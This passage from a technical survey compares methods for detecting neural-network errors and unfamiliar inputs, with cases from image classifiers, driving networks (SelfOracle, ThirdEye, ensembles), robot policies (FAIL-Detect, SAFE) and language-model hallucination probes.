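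The one-feature cat-and-dog classifier shows what the sum adds. The cats, dogs and OOD inputs have the same distributions as before. Let both $c_{in}$ and $c_{out}$ be 0.3, so the penalty for accepting an in-distribution error is 0.4.

| | Image at 2 | Image at 5 | Image at −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a classification error | 0.001 | 0.50 | about 0 |
| Density ratio, OOD to in-distribution | 0.16 | 0.44 | 140 |
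| Error term | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| OOD term | 0.05 | 0.13 | 42 |
| Sum | 0.05 | 0.33 | 42 |
| Decision | accept | reject | reject |

For the image at 5, neither term exceeds 0.3, but their sum does. Two monitors that each compared one term with 0.3 would both accept this image. A system like the one for runway detection, which rejects an output only if at least one monitor rejects it, can therefore miss inputs that are moderately suspicious for two reasons.

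The rule also shows why softmax alone can fail. Suppose a network assigns a softmax probability of 0.5 to cat and 0.5 to dog for each of two images. One image certainly shows a cat or a dog, while the other has a 90% chance of showing something else. Both have the same maximum softmax probability, so no threshold on it can separate them.

Narasimhan and colleagues criticise SIRC because it multiplies its two parts, whereas the best rule adds them. If the maximum softmax is exactly 1, SIRC gives the highest score no matter how unusual the features are. If the maximum softmax is 0.9999 and the residual score is six standard deviations below average, the combined score falls only to that of an ordinary input with a softmax of 0.998. SIRC may therefore accept new-class inputs that the network classifies with near certainty, even when their features are very unusual.

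### Estimating the density ratio

The best rule requires the density of OOD inputs, which a designer rarely knows. Narasimhan and colleagues replaced the density ratio with an existing OOD score and tested this on an ImageNet network with eight OOD sets, weighting accepted OOD inputs three times as heavily as in-distribution errors. The results are areas under a risk curve, so lower is better.

With the residual as the OOD score, their rule beat softmax on five of the eight sets and did worse on the other three. On photographs of faces, for example, the area fell from 0.241 to 0.145. When the researchers used the sum of the absolute feature values instead, the rule was worse than softmax on all eight sets. SIRC with that weak score stayed within 0.012 of softmax on every set. The additive rule is optimal when its inputs are accurate, but SIRC seems safer when the OOD score may be poor.

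The designer can also estimate the ratio from unlabelled inputs recorded in deployment. The designer trains a model to distinguish known in-distribution inputs from the recorded inputs, then corrects for the in-distribution inputs among them. *SCOD* (2024) proposes a similar method that learns from training data and unlabelled inputs from a real deployment.

Narasimhan and colleagues tested this approach on CIFAR-100. When the recorded mixture contained the same kind of OOD images as the test, the version that learned from it was the best method on five of seven OOD sets. When they recorded random images and tested on other sets, the version with a ready-made OOD score did better on four of five. Recorded inputs therefore help if later OOD inputs resemble earlier ones.

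### Setting thresholds for unknown failures

Whichever scores a designer combines, the system needs a threshold, and the failures it will face are usually unknown. For this situation, Dang and colleagues recommend tuning on in-distribution data alone, as mentioned earlier, and choosing the threshold with the highest geometric mean:

$$\text{g-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall on errors} \times \text{share of correct outputs accepted}}$$

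A monitor that rejects everything has a g-mean of 0 but can have a high F1. If 80% of the outputs in the tuning set are wrong, rejecting all of them gives a precision of 0.8, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.89. The researchers largely avoided this problem by balancing the numbers of wrong and correct outputs before computing F1. The resulting monitors caught more errors than those tuned with the g-mean but also discarded more correct outputs.

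Adding other threats to the tuning set failed even when the set also contained samples of the threat used in the test. With eight other threats in the set, including the relevant one made no significant difference. In one case, a Mahalanobis monitor faced an adversarial attack on a CIFAR-10 network. The mixed threats included heavily altered images that the network still classified correctly and barely altered ones that it got wrong, which spread out the scores of both groups. As a result, the monitor rejected too much when tuned with F1 and accepted too much when tuned with the g-mean.

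The usual practice of accepting 95% of correct outputs also scored lower on both F1 and the g-mean than tuning with the g-mean did. It discarded fewer correct outputs but missed more errors.

The g-mean also has a weakness, because it can score random rejection above a better monitor. Rejecting half of all outputs at random gives a g-mean of 0.50. The box monitor for runway detection has a g-mean of only 0.43 because it catches 20% of errors, although its rejections are much better than random ones. Adding the image monitor raises the g-mean to 0.51, even though that monitor adds little more than random rejection would. When the harm from each kind of mistake is known, it is better to minimise the total harm directly.

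Software can tune monitors automatically if designers know which failures to expect. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that adjusts monitors for a given network and goal, such as detecting as many blurry images as possible while accepting at least 70% of in-distribution ones. The paper also shows that a monitor's performance can depend heavily on the type of failure. Of 19 scores compared on a network for handwritten digits, GradNorm, which is based on the network's gradients, was the best at detecting Gaussian noise, with an AUROC of 0.89. On digits with inverted colours its AUROC was 0, meaning that every inverted digit scored as more normal than every ordinary one. A version of Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.66 on the noise and 1.00 on the inverted digits.

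When monitors are combined, their thresholds also have to share one limit on how many correct outputs the system rejects. If two monitors each accept 95% of correct outputs and their mistakes are independent, the system accepts only about 90%. To keep 95% overall, each monitor would have to accept about 97.5%, which lowers its recall of errors. A second monitor is worth adding only if it catches more errors than the first one misses because of its looser threshold.

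## What counts as an error in driving, robot control and text generation

The monitors described so far judge one output against one correct answer. A network that steers a car produces ten or more steering angles a second, and a slightly odd angle in one frame usually does no harm. In such a system, an error occurs over a sequence of outputs, as when a car leaves the road seconds after the steering went wrong or a robot drops a cup halfway through its task. In generated text, a fluent paragraph may contain one false sentence. What counts as unfamiliar also varies, and may be a single frame, a whole run, a task or a kind of text.

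False alarms also add up over repeated decisions. Suppose a monitor checks a robot 100 times during a run and wrongly raises an alarm in 1% of checks. If the checks were independent, the monitor would interrupt $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%, of successful runs. The designer therefore has to limit false alarms over a whole run or a stretch of time. The alarm also has to come early enough for a driver or a fallback system to act.

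### Steering angles and crashes

Stocco, Calzana, Weiss and Tonella (2019) presented SelfOracle, an early monitor for driving networks, in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*. They point out that nobody usually knows the best steering angle for a new scene, or how large a deviation from it should count as an error. In a 90-degree bend, for example, a network might steer half as sharply at 30 mph as at 60 mph. They therefore define a misbehaviour as a violation of the whole car's requirements caused by the network's outputs, and they count collisions and departures from the road.

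SelfOracle uses only the camera images:

1. The designer trains an autoencoder to rebuild images of normal driving.
2. For each image, the monitor computes the average squared difference between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones.
3. The designer fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive values, to these differences and sets the threshold for an acceptable false-alarm rate.
4. In operation, the monitor averages the differences over the last few frames and raises an alarm if the average exceeds the threshold.

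The averaging prevents alarms about single odd frames. With a threshold of 4 and an average over three frames, the values 1, 1, 7, 1, 1 don't trigger an alarm because the average never exceeds 3. Three consecutive values of 5 trigger one because their average is 5.

The researchers ran 72 simulations with three driving networks on three tracks, in normal conditions and with changes such as darkness, rain, snow and fog. An alarm counted as a success only if it fell in a three-second window that ended more than four seconds before the crash. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, the best autoencoder raised alarms in 77% of 526 such windows. It also raised alarms in 4.6% of windows in normal conditions, or roughly one a minute. A stricter threshold reduced these false alarms to 0.2% of windows, about one every 25 minutes, but the autoencoder then detected only 56% of the windows before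 crashes.

Many of its alarms were responses to the weather rather than to an approaching crash. At the looser threshold, only 28% of the alarms in altered conditions came before a misbehaviour. Detection also worked almost as well when the researchers required earlier warnings. They suggest that the altered tracks contained unusual features throughout, so the signal was present long before the car was in danger.

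The comparison included a distance-based monitor from an earlier system, DeepRoad. It caught only 33% of the windows before crashes, with a similar false-alarm rate in altered conditions. But it took its features from an ImageNet classifier and reduced them to three dimensions, so the comparison did not test distances inside the driving network.

### Faulty networks in good weather

Images alone give a monitor little sign that a badly trained network is failing in ordinary conditions. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) uses attention maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the steering angle. In the paper's example, the strong values lie along the edges of the lane during normal driving, but many lie in the background shortly before a failure. One version of the monitor measures how much the maps change from frame to frame. The researchers report that ThirdEye predicted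 up to 98% of failures, as much as three seconds ahead.

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared both monitors with deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. It measured uncertainty by the variance of the predicted steering angles, because a steering network has no softmax output. If three networks predict 4°, 5° and 6° for one frame and −10°, 5° and 20° for another, the average is 5° both times, but the variance is 0.7 for the first frame and 150 for the second.

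The test ran DAVE-2, a lane-keeping network that NVIDIA published in 2016, in Udacity's driving simulator. It covered 265 failures in three groups. The first group came from extreme changes in light and weather, and the second from moderate ones. In the third, deliberately faulty networks drove in the same sunny conditions as in training, so their failures resemble in-distribution errors.

The next table gives recall and then precision, in percent, averaged over warnings one, two and three seconds before the failure.

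| Monitor | Extreme conditions | Moderate conditions | Faulty networks in sunshine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 100, 42 | 89, 91 | 92, 100 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 100, 100 | 90, 91 | 93, 98 |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 96, 22 | 83, 26 | 95, 63 |
| SelfOracle | 95, 72 | 84, 44 | 57, 65 |
| ThirdEye | 94, 19 | 75, 12 | 95, 43 |

SelfOracle caught nearly all failures in extreme conditions but little more than half of those caused by faulty networks. Its recall for the faulty networks was 82% one second before the failure and 41% three seconds before. A car about to leave the road probably has an unusual view, which an autoencoder can detect, but this warning comes late. At 30 mph, a car covers about 13 metres in one second and 40 metres in three.

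Across all three groups, the recall of the 50-network ensemble fell from 100% at one second to 84% at three seconds, while SelfOracle's fell from 94% to 64%. According to the abstract, ensembles detected most failures without any false alarms, but in extreme conditions this was true only of the largest ensemble shown. Ensembles of five and ten networks had a precision of 42% there, so more than half of their alarms were false.

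The ensembles' results are hard to transfer to a real car because of how the experiment was run. Grewal and colleagues reported each monitor at the threshold that gave it the best score on the test data. They also appear to have run the ensembles on images recorded in earlier simulations, using newly trained networks that drove reliably. If so, the uncertainty measured in the third group came from sound networks processing images from a car steered by a faulty one. This is a useful external check, but it does not show that a faulty network's own uncertainty would reveal its failures.

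The paper is also inconsistent about false alarms. It describes counting them in normal sunny runs, but later reports measuring precision in anomalous conditions. If the researchers counted false alarms only in sunny runs, precision does not reflect how often a monitor would stop a car that was handling the rain well.

The ensembles were fast enough for real-time use. Five networks took 2.5 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor and fifty took 17.7, compared with 12.8 for SelfOracle. ThirdEye was about 100 times slower than the ensembles because it computes an attention map for every image.

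The main distinction drawn in image classification also applies to driving, where a monitor that flags unfamiliar images misses many failures that occur in familiar conditions. Ensembles bring only small gains over the softmax score in classification, but that result does not apply directly to steering networks, which produce no softmax score to serve as a low-compute alternative. The 2024 comparison did not include coverage-based monitors or monitors that measure distances in the driving network's features, so it does not show how well they predict crashes.

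### Robots trained on successful examples

A robot policy is a network that turns camera images and the robot's state into movements. Many policies learn by imitating human demonstrations. Because the demonstrations are successful, a monitor fitted to them can only measure how far a new run differs from successful ones.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, tested nine such scores in a system called FAIL-Detect. Their best one uses a model that learns to turn familiar observations into random noise that follows a bell curve. If $O$ is an observation and $f$ the trained model, the score is

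$$\|Z\|^2, \qquad Z = O + f(O, 0)$$

An unfamiliar observation tends to produce a $Z$ that is too long to be typical noise, and therefore a high score.

Ordinary scores can change during a task, for example when the robot grasps an object, so FAIL-Detect uses a threshold that varies over time. At time $t$ the threshold is $\mu_t + h_t$, where $\mu_t$ is the average score of successful runs and $h_t$ is a margin. FAIL-Detect sets the margin by conformal prediction, which uses a separate set of successful runs to limit false alarms. With the settings used, a new successful run should stay below the threshold from start to finish with a probability of at least 95%, but only if it comes from the same conditions as the earlier runs. This probability does not measure how many failures the monitor will catch.

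The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failed runs flagged and the share of successful runs not flagged. Chance performance is 50%. The best score in each test averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. These figures are somewhat optimistic because a designer would not know in advance which score would be best. One score, the distance to the nearest of 64 cluster centres, was never the best in simulation but was more competitive on the real robots.

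Unfamiliar conditions did not always make the policies fail. When the researchers moved a camera up 10 cm in simulated runs, one policy's success rate fell from 85% to 63% on a task in which two arms pass a hammer, and from 77% to 53% on an assembly task. Thresholds set on ordinary runs still worked well after this change.

The scores worked much less well on real robots. In one test, the robot had to fold a crumpled towel next to an unfamiliar spatula, and in another it had to wipe up a spill with a towel of a new colour. The policies succeeded in 52% to 76% of these runs. Most scores performed worse with thresholds set on familiar runs, and in some tests nearly all successful runs triggered an alarm. Setting thresholds on successful runs in the new conditions can reduce this problem, but someone has to collect those runs first.

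Xu and colleagues note that many of the successful runs in unfamiliar conditions were slow or jerky, and suggest that these runs should perhaps count as failures. The detector's precision then depends on what counts as an error. Someone who cares only whether the towel gets folded would call an alarm during such a run false, while someone who must justify the robot's movements beforehand might accept it.

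### Robots trained on labelled failures

Treating every new situation as a failure makes even less sense for vision-language-action models, which follow written instructions and can attempt tasks absent from their training. *SAFE* (2025) cites success rates as high as 80–90% on familiar tasks and 30–60% on unfamiliar ones. A monitor that stopped every unfamiliar task would block the attempts that would have succeeded and still miss the failures on familiar tasks.

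SAFE instead learns from both successful and failed runs. People label only whether the whole run succeeded, not when it began to go wrong. A small network $g$ receives the robot model's last-layer features $e_\tau$ at each step, and one version of the monitor adds up its outputs:

$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma(g(e_\tau))$$

The function $\sigma$ keeps each term between 0 and 1, so the score rises quickly while the features resemble those of failed runs and slowly while they resemble those of successful ones. Another version, SAFE-LSTM, uses a network with a memory of earlier steps. Thresholds come from the same kind of conformal method as in FAIL-Detect.

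The researchers trained the monitors on some tasks and tested them on new runs of those tasks and on held-out tasks. The table shows the AUROC for detecting failed runs, averaged over four combinations of robot model and simulator.

| Monitor | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.803 | 0.675 |
| Nearest neighbours, by angle between features | 0.813 | 0.739 |
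| FAIL-Detect's best score, adapted | 0.797 | 0.710 |
| Variation among ten sampled actions | 0.713 | 0.708 |
| SAFE, summed scores | 0.814 | 0.780 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.823 | 0.770 |

Distance scores did nearly as well as SAFE on familiar tasks, but their performance dropped much more on unfamiliar ones. In one simulator, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.884 to 0.528, close to chance, while that of the summed SAFE score fell only from 0.895 to 0.848. A score based on the variation among sampled actions performed about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar tasks, perhaps because it compares the model's proposed actions with each other rather than with stored features.

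These results do not compare training on successes with training on failures, because the distance scores used failed runs too. They subtract the distance to features from failed runs from the distance to features from successful runs:

$$s_t = d(e_t, E_{\text{succ}}) - d(e_t, E_{\text{fail}})$$

The researchers adapted FAIL-Detect's score in the same way, so the table compares different uses of the same labels. A monitor given only successful runs might do even worse on unfamiliar tasks, since it could not distinguish a new way of succeeding from a failure. A fair test would give both kinds of monitor the same runs but withhold the failures from one.

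In one simulator, a run stops when the robot succeeds, while a failed run continues until time runs out, so a monitor could detect every failure just by counting steps. To prevent this, the researchers evaluated each run only up to the length of the shortest run of the same task.

On a real robot arm, all the monitors did much worse. The researchers collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth. SAFE was still the best monitor, but none had an AUROC above 0.64 on unfamiliar tasks. The researchers suggest that the arm fails at these tasks in more varied ways. In simulation, many failures of one model had similar features because its arm moved erratically and left the camera's view.

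On new tasks, SAFE also exceeded the chosen false-alarm limit in three of the five test settings. It raised alarms on too many successful runs because the unfamiliar tasks did not match the runs used to set the threshold.

Softmax confidence is hard to beat for finding an image classifier's errors, but it did poorly on two of the robot models, which output movements as a series of tokens, each with a softmax probability. A score based on the least probable token had an AUROC of 0.54 on unfamiliar tasks for one model and 0.69 for the other. Several movements can be equally good ways to pick up a cup, so a low probability may reflect a choice between them rather than a mistake. The experiments did not test boxes or activation patterns.

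### Text that looks familiar to the monitor

Text classifiers are the closest case to image classification, since each input has a label. In their 2025 paper on the limits of OOD detection, Li and colleagues tested one such classifier, the language model BART, on pairs of sentences. It classified 96.3% of familiar pairs correctly. They set each of four scores to accept 95% of such pairs, then applied the scores to two other data sets.

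| Unfamiliar text | Maximum softmax | Maximum logit | Entropy | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, from image captions | 95.6% | 95.0% | 95.7% | 95.0% |
| QNLI, from questions about Wikipedia | 82.6% | 88.4% | 82.7% | 88.3% |

The table shows the share of unfamiliar pairs accepted. On SNLI, the scores did no better than accepting 95% of all inputs at random. On QNLI, they did somewhat better, but still accepted more than four out of five pairs.

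This is a clear failure of OOD detection, but not necessarily of error detection. The paper does not give the model's accuracy on either unfamiliar set, so the number of errors among the accepted pairs is unknown.

### Which text is in-distribution?

It is hard even to say which inputs are OOD for a text-generating model. Developers often do not disclose the training text. Even if they did, a model trained on much of the public web has processed text on most subjects and in most styles. Training also has several stages, so a question about a rare disease may resemble general text from the first stage but none of the examples used for fine-tuning.

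Li and colleagues tested image networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, a large collection that is also the source of the new classes in ImageNet-OOD. Those networks were much better at detecting the new classes, although their accuracy on the known classes hardly changed. The final classifier had not been trained on the new classes, but the rest of the network had. Similarly, material that is new to a large language model's task has often appeared in its pre-training data.

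What counts as an error also depends on the level of detail. Li and colleagues describe a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If cats and dogs are equally common overall, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A model of individual breeds would make every dog look much less familiar than any cat, which is useless for detecting animals that are neither. A text monitor has the same problem if it treats a rare wording of a common fact as unfamiliar.

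A language model assigns a probability to any text, so one way to detect OOD inputs is to flag text with a low probability. Li and colleagues explain why an accurate probability model need not be a good detector. Suppose in-distribution values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD values follow one centred on 2, both with a variance of 1. A model that matches the in-distribution curve exactly treats −2 and 2 as equally unlikely, although 2 is much more likely to be OOD, and its AUROC is 0.86. A badly wrong model centred far below 0 assigns lower probabilities to larger values and reaches 0.92. The best ranking depends on the OOD data, which a model of in-distribution text does not describe.

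A practical alternative is to measure distances between hidden states, the features that a language model computes for a text. The designer can choose a reference collection, such as the requests that a customer-service system should handle, and measure how far a new request lies from it. This defines "in-distribution" by the intended use and requires no access to the training text. Relative Mahalanobis distance detected unfamiliar user requests well in the tests described earlier, but those tests did not measure whether the system's answers were correct.

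### False sentences

A false sentence on a familiar subject can have ordinary features, just as the features of a misclassified cat image can lie among those of correctly classified dogs. A detector that measures distance from a reference collection may then miss the error. Output uncertainty is more directly related to error, but the probability of a sentence also depends on its wording.

Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of France four times: "Paris", "It is Paris", "The capital is Paris" and "Paris, of course". If each wording counts as a separate answer, the entropy is $\log 4$, or 1.39. If the monitor groups answers by meaning, there is one group and the entropy is 0. Four answers naming different cities would give 1.39 with either method. Grouping by meaning therefore separates uncertainty about the fact from variation in wording. But the entropy is also 0 if the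 model repeats the same false answer four times.

*SAFE* adapted this idea to robots by grouping similar actions among ten samples. On unfamiliar tasks, grouping outperformed the least probable token for only one of the two token-producing models, with an AUROC of 0.81 compared with 0.69. For the other model, grouping had an AUROC of 0.51, compared with 0.54 for the least probable token. Drawing ten samples also made the first model 2.2 times slower, while SAFE's own method added less than 1% to the running time.

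A trained probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's hidden states as input and learns from examples labelled true or false. SAFE applies the same approach to robots, following earlier work that used probes to detect hallucinations (fluent but false statements). A probe is trained directly to detect errors and needs only one answer from the model. However, it requires labelled mistakes, and later mistakes may differ from those in its training data. Image classifiers trained to recognise one OOD set lost much of their advantage on another, and SAFE's detection got worse on unfamiliar tasks. A probe for false sentences should therefore also be tested on subjects absent from its training.

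The robot results are useful evidence about hidden states because vision-language-action models grew out of models for images and text. They show that hidden states can contain information about failure that token probabilities miss. But a robot's failure, such as dropping a cup, often changes the next camera image, while a false date need not change anything outside the text. We therefore need tests on text labeled for truth to learn whether distance scores or probes find false sentences better than output uncertainty does.
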